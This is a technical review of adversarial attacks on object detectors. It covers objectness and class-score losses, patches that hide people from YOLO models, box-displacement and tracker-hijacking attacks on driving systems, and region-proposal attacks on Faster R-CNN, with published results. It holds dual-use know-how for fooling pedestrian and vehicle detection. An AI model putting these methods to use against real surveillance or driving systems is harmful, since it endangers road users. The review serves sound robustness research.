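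The creation attack uses a sticker to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign on a bare surface. Its optimisation first raises a box's objectness to 0.2, then raises the box's "stop sign" probability. The detector kept any box for which the product of the two was at least 0.1, so at an objectness of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 was enough. This order probably helps because objectness is close to zero on a blank wall, so raising the probability hardly changes the product until objectness has risen.

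YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, when several copies of the sticker were on a cupboard and an office wall. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary. They simulated fewer changes of viewpoint than for the disappearance attack, and the stickers were more sensitive to their size, their surroundings and camera movement.

### Three losses for hiding a person

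People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary in clothing, size and pose. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a patch for the purpose, about 40 cm square, that a person holds in front of the body. They compared objectness with the class score directly by optimising patches for three different quantities in YOLOv2: the highest objectness score in the image, the highest "person" score, and the product of the two. The full loss for the objectness version is

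$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

where $L_{\text{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score. At each step they pasted the current patch onto every person in a batch of photographs, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise, and adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the loss.

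They tested the patches on the Inria images, a collection of photographs mostly showing whole pedestrians, and measured recall at a detection threshold of 0.4:

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

Recall on the clean images is 100% by definition, because the team used YOLOv2's own detections on those images as the correct answers. The noise patch is a more useful baseline. Covering part of the person with noise lowered recall by 13 points. Compared with noise, the class-score patch lowered recall by only about 10 more points, while the objectness patch lowered it by 61 more.

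Thys and colleagues attribute the weakness of class-based losses to the patch's tendency to turn into a picture of another class. One patch, trained to minimize the product of the objectness and "person" scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2's "teddy bear" score overpowered its "person" score. This fits the gradient above, because minimizing the product no longer pushes objectness down once the "person" score has collapsed. Thys and colleagues add that such a patch should transfer poorly to a detector whose training data contain no teddy bears.

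This describes the patches well but does not fully explain the recall figures. If the test counts only "person" boxes, a person whom the detector calls a teddy bear is a miss, so a successful change of class should *lower* recall. Another explanation, which the team did not test, is that the class loss acted on the wrong boxes. YOLO learns class scores only from boxes assigned to an object, so a box on empty pavement can have a high "person" score but produce no detection because its objectness is low. Box B in the street photograph, with 0.6 for "person" and 0.1 for objectness, is an example. A loss that minimises the highest "person" score in the image may use many steps on such boxes, whereas the objectness loss always acts on a box with high objectness.

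When the detector still found a person, the patch was usually not at the person's centre, where the optimisation had always placed it. The tests with printed patches produced video footage but no measured success rates. The patches transferred poorly to very different detectors such as Faster R-CNN, whose final detection score does not include objectness.

### TOG: an objectness attack from the training loss

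Eykholt's and Thys's groups each wrote a loss for the score they wanted to change. The TOG ("targeted adversarial objectness gradient") attacks of Chow and colleagues instead start from the detector's training loss. The vanishing attack sets the target output to an empty list, which leaves only the "no object" term of YOLOv3's training loss. That term pushes the objectness of empty boxes towards 0, so the attack targets only objectness.

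This term has practical advantages over the losses in the patch papers. Its slope with respect to the raw objectness output is proportional to $\hat{C}_i$, whereas a loss that minimises the score itself has a slope of $\hat{C}_i(1-\hat{C}_i)$. For a box with an objectness of 0.99, the slopes are 0.99 and about 0.01 when the term's weight $\lambda$ is 1, so TOG has a large gradient on confident boxes, where the simpler loss has almost none. TOG also sums over all the boxes, whereas a loss on the highest score acts on one box at a time. In the street photograph, that loss would lower A's objectness until C's was higher, and only then start to lower C's.

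The first paper's fabrication attack raises the whole training loss, which increases objectness in most boxes but lowers it in the boxes on real objects, partly counteracting the attack. In the second paper, Chow and colleagues kept only the objectness term for an empty list of objects, and fabrication became stronger on every detector that both papers tested. Mean average precision under the attack fell from 1.41% to 0.25% for YOLOv3 and from 8.34% to 0.50% for SSD512. The clean figures were the same in both papers.

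In a mislabelling attack, the attacker chooses a false class for each object. The "most-likely" version uses the class with the second-highest score, and the "least-likely" version uses the one with the lowest. The second paper reports that with least-likely targets, fewer than 80% of the objects received the chosen label, although nearly all lost their correct one.

### YOLOv3 and SSD under the same attacks

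TOG can attack detectors with and without an objectness score, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much the score matters. SSD has no objectness score and relies on its "background" class instead. The first paper gives these results on the PASCAL VOC test images, as mAP in per cent at IoU 0.5, with the usual budget of about 8/255. The two YOLOv3 models have different backbones, Darknet-53 and the smaller MobileNetV1, and the two SSD models have different input sizes.

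| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (least likely) | Universal vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1 | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 | 46.17 |

SSD resisted vanishing and fabrication attacks somewhat better than YOLOv3, but not mislabelling attacks. This suggests that a separate objectness score, which SSD lacks, gives the attacker a direct way to hide or invent objects, and that without one the attacker has to manipulate the class scores, where SSD is no more robust than YOLOv3.

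Part of this reading does not hold. The gap in fabrication almost disappears in the second paper, where SSD300 falls to 0.57% and the main YOLOv3 model to 0.25%, so most of the gap came from the first attack loss. The mislabelling results show no difference between the families, since both SSD figures lie between those of the two YOLOv3 models.

The gap under vanishing attacks is more robust. It remains in the second paper, at 5.54% for SSD300 against 0.32% for YOLOv3, and also appears when a single universal pattern is used to hide every object. Faster R-CNN used the same VGG-16 backbone as the SSD models, yet the vanishing attack reduced its mAP from 67.37% to 0.14%, so this backbone alone cannot explain SSD's resistance. Faster R-CNN has an objectness score, but only in its proposal stage.

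This still does not prove that the objectness score causes the difference, because nobody here trained the same detector with and without it. The detectors also differ in input size, number of candidates and training, and SSD's training loss ignores most of its empty boxes. A mAP near zero is also a poor measure of how many objects vanished, because a few correct boxes with very low scores can keep it above zero. SSD's advantage is small in practice, since SSD300 still lost 93% of its mAP.

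Perturbations made on YOLOv3 did not transfer well to SSD. In a separate test, the second paper used untargeted TOG, which raises the whole training loss. Images perturbed using the main YOLOv3 model lowered SSD300's mAP only from 76.11% to 72.70%, while images perturbed using SSD300 lowered YOLOv3's from 83.43% to 56.87%. Sharing a backbone did not help the attack transfer much, as images perturbed using Faster R-CNN left SSD300 at 75.80%. Changing the image size weakened the attack less than changing the detector. Shrinking YOLOv3's input from 416 to 352 pixels a side raised its mAP under attack from 0.56% to only 25.26%.

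### After the objectness score

Ultralytics' *detection head* page lists an objectness score for YOLOv1 through YOLOv5. YOLOv8, released in 2023, does not have one. *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8*, from the documentation of the open-source YOLO toolkit MMYOLO, lists the removal of the objectness branch among the major changes to the head. The objectness term was also removed from the training loss, leaving only classification and box regression.

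The detection head in Ultralytics' published YOLOv8 code has no objectness output and ranks boxes by their highest class score. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) incorrectly describes YOLOv8 as having an objectness score with its own sigmoid.

The code initialises the class scores to suit their new role of marking boxes as empty. On the finest grid of a 640-pixel image, every class score starts training at about 0.00001, so a box counts as empty until training raises its scores. In YOLOv3, the class scores of an empty box could take any value, because a low objectness score cancelled them.

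An attacker can adapt TOG's derivation to this design. MMYOLO states that YOLOv8's classification loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a yes-or-no question. If the wanted output is an empty list, the right answer is "no" for every class in every box, and the classification loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_c \log(1 - p_{i,c})$$

This loss has the same form as the "no object" term, with class scores in place of objectness. Its slope with respect to each raw class score is proportional to $p_{i,c}$, so the attack still concentrates on the highest scores. It also covers all the classes, which avoids the class takeover that a loss on "person" alone allows. The attacker has more scores to keep low, although most start close to zero. A 640-pixel image gives 8,400 boxes with 80 class scores each, or 672,000 scores, compared with 25,200 objectness scores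 in YOLOv3. Removing the objectness score therefore takes away a convenient target but does not prevent vanishing attacks.

### What recent patches minimise

*AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for self-driving cars, still uses an objectness loss as its example of how a patch lowers a detector's confidence.

One option is to keep attacking an older detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimised the highest objectness score of a YOLOv3 model trained to find cars from the air. They acknowledge that YOLOv3 is not recent and say they chose it partly because it predicts objectness explicitly. With a patch pasted on the car's roof, mAP fell from 56.22% to 5.98%, although a random patch already reduced it to 20.01%. (They do not state the IoU limit.)

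Woo and Lee's results also show that a larger fall in objectness does not always mean a larger fall in accuracy. They trained patches with and without simulated rain, fog and other weather. The patches trained without weather lowered objectness more in every test, so Woo and Lee conclude that the weather simulation does not help. But the patches trained with weather reduced mAP more in all the same tests. The roof patch trained with weather cut objectness by 53.76%, compared with 72.59% without it, but left mAP at 4.10%, compared with 5.98%. A detector drops a box once its score is below the threshold, so lowering the score further increases the average reduction without hiding anything more.

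The objectness ratios from the outdoor tests also do not show how often the detector missed the car. In these tests, drones and a camera about 40 metres up filmed cars with printed patches. At the lower site, roof patches lowered average objectness to 20–34% of its normal value. Strips laid around the car, which had lowered objectness most in the digital tests, left it at 43% for one car and 75% for another.

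Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, multiplied the average object confidence by a classification loss and optimised one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. On COCO images, at an IoU threshold of 0.45, removing the classification loss weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN, raising mAP from 29.27% to 34.23%. It made the attack very slightly stronger on YOLOv5, where mAP fell from 23.61% to 23.32%, and stronger on SSD, which they had not used in the optimisation, where mAP fell from 32.08% to 30.29%. The Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 results fit the detectors' designs, since YOLOv5 multiplies its class scores by objectness and Faster R-CNN's final score does not include it. The SSD result does not fit, because SSD has no objectness score and should have behaved like Faster R-CNN.

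Attacks on newer models have moved to the class scores. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses the highest raw class scores from both heads of YOLOv10 in its loss, because recent YOLO versions no longer compute objectness. The patches resemble military camouflage. Each consists of flat-coloured cells around 256 points, and the optimisation moves the points but keeps the colours fixed. When patches were pasted onto people in COCO photographs, average precision for "person", averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.45 with randomly placed points and between 0.39 and 0.42 with optimised ones. When the pattern covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, the best one lowered average precision from 0.70 to 0.26. The clothing patterns also worked on YOLOv9, YOLO11 and YOLO12, which were not used to produce them. The drop averaged about 0.37 across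 all the tested models, ranging from 0.18 for one version of YOLOv9 to 0.51 for one version of YOLOv10.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also works on the class scores. It minimises the confidence of all pedestrian candidates at the classification head and adds a term for the position of the boxes. The black-box PatchBandit attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* rewards any drop in the confidence of the image's top class, and cannot distinguish a fall in objectness from a fall in the class score. In one test it suppressed that class in 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries to the detector and a patch area of 8.3%, though the detector may still have reported the object as another class.

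## Box position and size

Every candidate box has four numbers for its position and size. An attacker can try to change these numbers instead of the box's scores, so that the detector still detects a person with high confidence but draws the box in the wrong place. Such attacks are less common than attacks on scores, and researchers disagree about how much harm a misplaced box does.

### From offsets to a box

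In Faster R-CNN, shape regression starts from an anchor with centre $(x_a, y_a)$, width $w_a$ and height $h_a$. The network outputs four offsets, which give the box as

$$x = x_a + w_a t_x,\quad y = y_a + h_a t_y,\quad w = w_a e^{t_w},\quad h = h_a e^{t_h}$$

For an anchor 128 pixels wide, adding 0.1 to $t_x$ moves the box about 13 pixels to the right, and adding 0.1 to $t_w$ makes it about 11% wider. YOLOv3 computes width and height the same way but passes the centre offsets through the logistic function, which keeps each candidate's centre inside its grid cell. The largest cells are 32 pixels wide, so no centre can move more than 32 pixels sideways. YOLOv8 predicts the distances from a grid point to the four sides of the box, and DETR predicts the centre and size directly.

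The older way to train these outputs is to minimise the squared error between the predicted and correct offsets. Faster R-CNN and SSD use a variant called smooth L1, which grows linearly when the error is large. YOLOv8 and many other recent detectors use overlap losses based on $1 - \text{IoU}$.

When an attacker tries to raise the squared error of a box that fits well, the gradient is almost zero at first and grows as the box moves away. With IoU, the gradient is strongest at the start. Moving a 100-pixel box by one pixel lowers its IoU by about 0.02, but once the box no longer overlaps the object, the IoU stays at zero and has no gradient.

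Suppose a box of 100 × 100 pixels fits a person exactly, and an attack moves it 40 pixels sideways without changing its score. The old and new positions share 60 × 100 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000, so the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or about 0.43. With the usual limit of 0.5, an evaluator counts a missed person and a false detection. Yet the detector still reports a person, as confidently as before, 40 pixels from the right place. (In YOLOv3 this would have to be a different candidate from a neighbouring cell, because 40 pixels is more than one cell's width.)

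### Pushing boxes off their objects

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, compared an attack on box shape with an attack on class scores, using the same detectors and images. Their shape loss is

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \exp\left[-\sum_j z_j\,\lVert t_j-\bar{t}_j\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $t_j$ is the four predicted offsets of candidate $j$, $\bar{t}_j$ is the four correct ones, and $\lVert t_j-\bar{t}_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squared differences. The factor $z_j$ is 1 for candidates that have an IoU above 0.5 with a real object and a score above 0.1, and 0 for all others. Minimising the loss increases the squared error, which pushes the boxes of candidates with $z_j = 1$ away from their objects.

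The attack changes pixels only in a few small background patches, which are at least a fifth of the largest object's side length away from every object. The changes are too faint for a person to notice. Changes to the background can affect the boxes because the features at an object's location also depend on its surroundings.

The team attacked 13 detectors on 2,000 COCO images. The table shows some of the results as mAP in per cent at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. In the last column, the attack also includes a loss that creates false objects in the background. RFB is a single-stage detector similar to SSD.

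| Detector | Clean | Class loss | Shape loss | Both, plus false objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 70.0 / 60.0 | 38.3 / 30.1 | 42.3 / 27.2 | 36.8 / 31.7 |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 48.3 / 37.0 | 36.9 / 26.4 | 31.0 / 18.0 | 24.5 / 17.4 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 / 36.0 | 40.0 / 28.5 | 33.9 / 20.7 | 33.3 / 21.8 |
| RFB, ResNet-50 | 48.9 / 40.3 | 36.2 / 27.4 | 43.7 / 38.4 | 26.1 / 20.5 |

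The shape loss did more damage than the class loss on 12 of the 13 detectors at the 0.7 limit, but on only 8 at the 0.5 limit. One would expect this if the attack moves boxes without removing them, since a slightly misplaced box fails the stricter test first. Four of the five detectors on which the class loss did more damage at 0.5 were versions of Faster R-CNN. In Faster R-CNN, the attack acts on the region proposals, and Li and colleagues point out that the second stage can partly correct a displaced proposal.

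The effects of the class and shape losses did not add up when the two were used together. On SSD with the VGG-16 backbone, the pair left mAP at 36.3% (at IoU 0.5), which made it barely more effective than the class loss alone and less effective than the shape loss alone. The team suggests that the limit on distortion may stop the combined attack early. The exponential in the shape loss may also be responsible, although nobody tested this. As the summed error grows, the exponential and its gradient shrink towards zero, so the class loss determines almost the whole direction of the attack.

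The patches made with all three losses barely transferred between single-stage and two-stage detectors. The effect was modest even between detectors with the same type of backbone. Patches made on YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv2's score from 46.6% to 39.9%.

An attacker can also choose where the boxes should go. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) pulls the top-left and bottom-right corners of each selected box towards (0, 0), the corner of the image. This moves and shrinks the box, and a box that reached the target would have no area. NumbOD measures the distance to the target with the smooth L1 loss, so the gradient does not disappear when the box leaves the object. It also has a loss that lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the background, and another that concentrates the changes in the fine detail of the image. Other attacks shrink boxes for a different purpose, to keep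 NMS from deleting duplicates.

With full access to a Faster R-CNN and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the complete attack lowered mAP at IoU 0.5 on COCO from 50.98% to 0.38%. Without the box loss, mAP fell to 0.41%, and without the class loss, it fell to 8.67%. The class loss was therefore enough to reduce mAP to almost zero, which left too little mAP for the test to show what the box loss added. The 8.67% result shows that an attack with no classification loss can still do great damage, though some of that damage may come from the changes to fine detail, which Zhou and colleagues did not test alone.

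### Moving boxes without gradients

*Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses box positions in a black-box attack called PRFA. The attacker sees only the final boxes and each box's top score, and has to find a perturbation by trial and error.

PRFA's objective depends on how confident the detector is. While a box has a score of at least 0.90, the attack tries to reduce its IoU with the true boxes of the same class. Below 0.90, it tries to reduce the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong one. To search for a perturbation, PRFA:

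1. picks rectangles in areas likely to contain an object;
2. adds a small change to each, with opposite signs in its two halves;
3. queries the detector and keeps the change if the objective improves.

The opposite signs are meant to make the detector split one object into several boxes. This kind of search needs no gradient, so it can use IoU even though NMS and the score threshold remove most candidates before the attacker sees them.

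On 100 COCO images, with pixel changes limited to about 13 of the 256 brightness levels, PRFA lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.72 to 0.42 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 0.57 to 0.19 at a threshold of 0.75. It used an average of 3,331 queries per image. mAP fell by 42% at the looser threshold and 67% at the stricter one, so many of the surviving boxes probably fit poorly. Square Attack, an older search method, lowered mAP to 0.50 and 0.26 with the same objective. Liang and colleagues did not test the objective without its IoU part, so how much that part contributed is unknown.

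Images made by querying Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP at IoU 0.5 from 0.70 to 0.39, while images made by querying YOLOv3 itself lowered it only to 0.46. The Faster R-CNN images also transferred much better than the background patches did.

### Does a misplaced box count as a miss?

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that mAP makes patch attacks look more dangerous than they are. They describe two common cases in which mAP falls sharply even though the detector still responds to the person. In one, the patch breaks one good box into several partial ones, such as one on the head and one on the legs. None reaches an IoU of 0.5, so the evaluation counts several false detections and a missed person. In the other, a single box remains but covers only part of the person. A self-driving car would probably brake in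 both cases. The usual attack success rate has the same problem, because it also counts a person as missed when no box reaches the IoU threshold.

Their alternative is the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the person's true box, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The 100-pixel box in the example would have to move 100 pixels, not 34, for the attack to succeed.

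The team pasted patches onto people in eight collections of photographs, seven of them from driving. For patches made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, the averages were:

| Patch | PASR (higher means a stronger attack) | mAP (lower means a stronger attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 23.07% | 82.50% |
| AdvTshirt (2020) | 44.91% | 62.86% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 26.03% | 53.39% |
| P3A, the team's own attack | 47.46% | 27.00% |

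mAP and PASR rank the older attacks differently. T-SEA, which minimises objectness, lowered mAP by 29 points more than a random pattern did, but it hid a person in only 3% more of the images. AdvTshirt, a pattern designed for clothing, lowered mAP less but hid a person far more often. The table therefore supports the criticism of mAP. P3A's own lead also looks smaller under PASR, where it beats AdvTshirt by less than 3 points on this detector, though by about 20 on SSD.

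PASR has its own weaknesses. It counts an image as a success if even one person is hidden, so a patch that hid each person independently with a probability of only 5% would succeed on 40% of images of ten people. This may partly explain why even random patterns score 16% to 23%. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches their true box, so a neighbour's box can make a hidden person count as detected. Cao and colleagues also assume that a car will respond safely to any box, however small, that touches a pedestrian. They cite strict safety rules for pedestrian detection in support, but did not test the assumption on a driving system.

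### Multiplying scores by overlap

Of the nine earlier patch attacks whose losses Cao's team lists, eight minimise only scores, although one of these uses IoU to choose which box to attack. P3A minimises overlap as well. For each training image it takes the ten candidates with the highest product of objectness $o_j$ and person score $p_j$, and minimises

$$L = \max_j\; o_j\, p_j\, \text{IoU}(b_j, b_{\max})$$

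where $b_j$ is the candidate's box and $b_{\max}$ is the largest person in the image, who is usually the closest to the car. The attack therefore works first on boxes that are both confident and well placed.

Before settling on this loss, the team tried lowering IoU alone. IoU fell only to about 0.6, which for a box of constant size corresponds to a sideways shift of a quarter of its width. The detector's confidence barely dropped, and the attack failed even on a single image. NumbOD, by contrast, still did a great deal of damage without its class loss. But NumbOD changes every pixel of one particular image and has a fixed target position for each box, while a patch covers only part of a person and has to work on many images.

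IoU alone also did not help in the later ablation, which varied the loss and used YOLOv3 to make the patches. But this was a hard test for IoU, because the ten candidates were chosen at random. Most candidates in a photograph do not touch the person, so their IoU has no gradient. Multiplying IoU by either objectness or the class score worked better, and multiplying all three worked best.

That result shows that an overlap loss needs the scores, but it does not show how much adding overlap improves on the scores alone, because every version in the ablation contained IoU. The rise from T-SEA's 26.03% to P3A's 47.46% on Faster R-CNN does not isolate the effect of overlap either, since P3A also changed the training images. It padded about half of them to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels so that people appeared as small as they do in driving footage, and the team found that padding generally improved transfer.

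The advantage was less consistent on ordinary photographs. The team made patches on eight detectors and tested each on two collections of low-resolution images, which gives 16 comparisons with T-SEA. P3A lowered mAP further in 15 but achieved a higher PASR in only 11. This is weak support for a loss that Cao's team designed around PASR, although training on padded images may have hurt its results here.

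The loss also gives too little weight to boxes with a high score but a low IoU. If the detector reports a small box on the head with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.09, the product is only 0.08, so the attack targets it last, even though that box alone is enough for the attack to fail under PASR. Cao's team found failures of this kind, with one box on the head and another over the patch and legs. They suspect that the patch had come to resemble a head.

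In a small physical test, a person held a patch printed on A4 paper while a car approached at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 9 frames for T-SEA's patch. It reliably detected a person holding a blank sheet.

### Hijacking a tracker

Under PASR, an attack that moves a box 40 pixels fails if the box still touches the person. This is reasonable for a single photograph, but a car's software tracks each object across video frames, where a small displacement can do more harm than a missing box.

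Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied the usual design of object trackers. A tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where its box will be in the next frame, and matches the predictions to the new detections, commonly by IoU. To ignore brief errors, it starts a new track only after several frames of detections and keeps an old one for a while after its object disappears. For video at 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are 6 frames to start a track and 60 to drop one. An attack that only hides an object must therefore succeed for 60 frames in a row to guarantee that the tracker drops the object's track.

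Tracker hijacking exploits the velocity estimate. Suppose the 100-pixel box belongs to a parked car that stays still in the image, and the tracker accepts any match with an IoU above 0.3. For one frame, the attacker removes the true box and creates one 40 pixels to the left. Its IoU of 0.43 is enough for a match, so the tracker estimates that the car is moving left. If the tracker gives the detection full weight, it predicts that the car will be 80 pixels to the left of its true position in the next frame. The attack then ends and the detector reports the true box again, but its IoU with the prediction is only 2,000/18,000, or 0.11. The tracker treats the real car as a new object and may keep the false track for up to two seconds.

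A parked car can thus seem to pull out into the road, which may cause an emergency stop. A car ahead can also seem to move out of the lane, and the tracker's output then omits the real car for the 6 frames (0.2 seconds) it takes to create a new track.

Real trackers give a new detection only partial weight, so attacking one frame is often not enough. In 20 driving clips with YOLOv3 as the detector, hijacking took two to three frames on average. It succeeded nearly every time with three attacked frames, while hiding the car for three frames succeeded in at most 25% of cases. An attack counted as successful if the tracker no longer matched the real object to any existing track, regardless of whether this would cause a crash.

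Creating the displaced box takes more than shape regression, because the attacker in effect replaces one candidate box with another and then adjusts the replacement. The loss that Jia and colleagues used lowers the scores of boxes on the real object, raises the score of the new box, and penalises squared errors in the new box's centre and size.

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this balance hard to achieve. When they repeated the earlier attack with the tracker from Baidu's Apollo driving software, it succeeded in 24.8% of cases on three detectors and in 8.3% on YOLOX. If the term for the new box had a low weight, the box disappeared, and if it had a high weight, either nothing changed or several boxes appeared. These rates do not necessarily contradict the earlier result of nearly 100%, which Jia's team describe as the success rate once three consecutive frames have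 been successfully attacked. That result measures how easily displaced boxes mislead a tracker, whereas the later test also reflects how hard it is to produce them.

ControlLoc first replaces the original box, then adjusts the new box's position and size. It picks a candidate in the grid cell where the new box should be centred and changes only the scores until that candidate survives NMS and the original box does not. It then switches to a regression loss that compares the candidate with the desired box, using $-\log(\text{IoU})$ and the squared distance between their centres. The scores come first because the candidate starts with a very low score and therefore a weak gradient, which the regression loss would otherwise outweigh.

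Across four detectors and four trackers, ControlLoc succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. In a separate comparison of patch positions, patches at a calculated position on the back of the car succeeded in 85% of cases, while patches at a random position there succeeded in 20%.

Ma and colleagues also tested printed patches, 29 inches square, on the back of a real car inside and on top of a parking structure. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of the videos. They then fed the resulting false tracks into the Apollo driving software in a simulator, and 81.3% of the runs ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. The simulation did not include the patch, so it tested how Apollo reacts to a hijacked track, not whether a patch would work at the simulated speeds.

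Some of this weakness lies in the tracker rather than the detector. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack in which the detector works normally and the attacker only moves along an unusual path. In black-box surveillance tests, BoT-SORT assigned the attacker a new identity 80% of the time and StrongSORT 60%, because both trackers are designed for objects that move in nearly straight lines. Attempts to pass the attacker's identity to a chosen target succeeded in only 5% of the tests with BoT-SORT and 0% with StrongSORT.

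## Region proposals

In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, the second stage classifies only the regions that the region proposal network (RPN) selects. An attacker can therefore make the detector miss an object by corrupting the RPN's proposals, before the detector computes any class scores.

### How the RPN selects regions

The RPN slides a window of 3 × 3 feature cells across the backbone's features in steps that correspond to 16 pixels of the image. With the VGG-16 backbone, each window depends on an area of the image 228 pixels wide. The nine anchors centred on each position combine three sizes (areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels) with three shapes.

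Each anchor gets six numbers. Two of them, for "object" and "not an object", pass through a softmax to give the objectness score. The other four are the box offsets. Ren and colleagues trained both outputs together with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{cls}}}\sum_i L_{\text{cls}}(p_i, p_i^*) + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{reg}}}\sum_i p_i^*\,L_{\text{reg}}(t_i, t_i^*)$$

Here $p_i$ is the objectness score of anchor $i$, and $p_i^*$ is its correct label (1 for an object, 0 for background). The predicted and correct offsets are $t_i$ and $t_i^*$, and the constants $N_{\text{cls}}$, $N_{\text{reg}}$ and $\lambda$ balance the two terms. An anchor is normally labeled as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. Training ignores the anchors in between. Because $p_i^*$ multiplies the offset term, the RPN learns offsets only from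 anchors labeled as objects.

After NMS, the RPN passes on the 300 regions with the highest objectness scores. As *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains, the second stage extracts the backbone's features inside each region and pools them to a fixed size. It computes class scores and final boxes only from these pooled features. If none of the 300 regions covers a person, no later step can detect that person.

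### What the second stage can repair

The second stage can correct a region that fits badly, but it cannot add a missing one. Ren and colleagues tested how much each RPN output matters. They trained a second stage on regions from an older method, left it unchanged, and varied the regions they gave it. These are the results on PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Regions given to the second stage | mAP |
|---|---|
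| 300 with the highest scores | 56.8% |
| 300 anchors without their offsets | 52.1% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 55.8% |
| 300 chosen at random | 51.4% |
| 100 chosen at random | 44.6% |

Removing the offsets lowered accuracy by less than five points, presumably because the second stage corrects the regions itself. Ignoring the scores barely lowered accuracy when 1,000 regions reached the second stage. An attack that only scrambled the scores would therefore do limited harm. To do more, it has to systematically push the regions on objects out of the selection.

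Suppressing the regions that cover an object is difficult because the RPN selects regions by rank, not by a fixed threshold. Suppose a dozen regions cover the person in the street photograph, each with a score of 0.9, and the 300th-highest score in the image is 0.05. An attack that lowers all twelve scores to 0.1 removes none of these regions, because they still rank in the top 300. The attack must lower their scores below 0.05 or raise hundreds of background regions above them. A near-duplicate can also replace a suppressed region, as with boxes A and C earlier.

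### R-AP: lowering scores and moving boxes

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked both outputs of the RPN together. Their attack, R-AP, changes the image to minimise

$$L = \sum_j z_j\left[\log s_j + (\Delta x_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\right]$$

The objectness score of proposal $j$ is $s_j$, and the four $\Delta$ terms are its predicted offsets. The factor $z_j$ is 1 for proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.4, and 0 for the rest. Minimising $\log s_j$ lowers the score, and minimising the squared terms moves every offset towards $\tau$, which the team set to 100,000.

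No box can get close to that target, because adding just 1 to both the width and height offsets multiplies a box's area by 7.4. The distant target serves only to pull the boxes steadily right and down and to enlarge them.

The loss also gives the offsets far more weight than the scores. The slope of $\log s_j$ with respect to the raw score is $1-s_j$, which is never more than 1, whereas the slope of each squared term is about −200,000. R-AP adds the terms without weights and rescales the total gradient to a fixed length. As written, the loss therefore makes R-AP almost entirely an attack on the offsets, unless the scores respond far more strongly to changes in the pixels than the offsets do. The paper's main results cover only the combined loss, so they do not test this.

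The attack runs for up to 210 steps. It stops early if no proposal has $z_j = 1$ or if the image becomes too distorted. In the experiments, every run used all 210 steps, which suggests that some targeted proposals always remained.

Li and colleagues computed perturbations on the RPNs of five Faster R-CNN models with different backbones and tested them on 3,000 COCO images. They also added the five perturbations together at half strength. The table gives mAP in per cent at IoU 0.5. The team did not use the RPN of the last detector, R-FCN.

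| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Perturbation from its own RPN | Sum of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 5.1 | 37.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 47.1 | 46.5 | 11.0 | 26.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| R-FCN | 60.1 | 59.9 | n/a | 47.0 |

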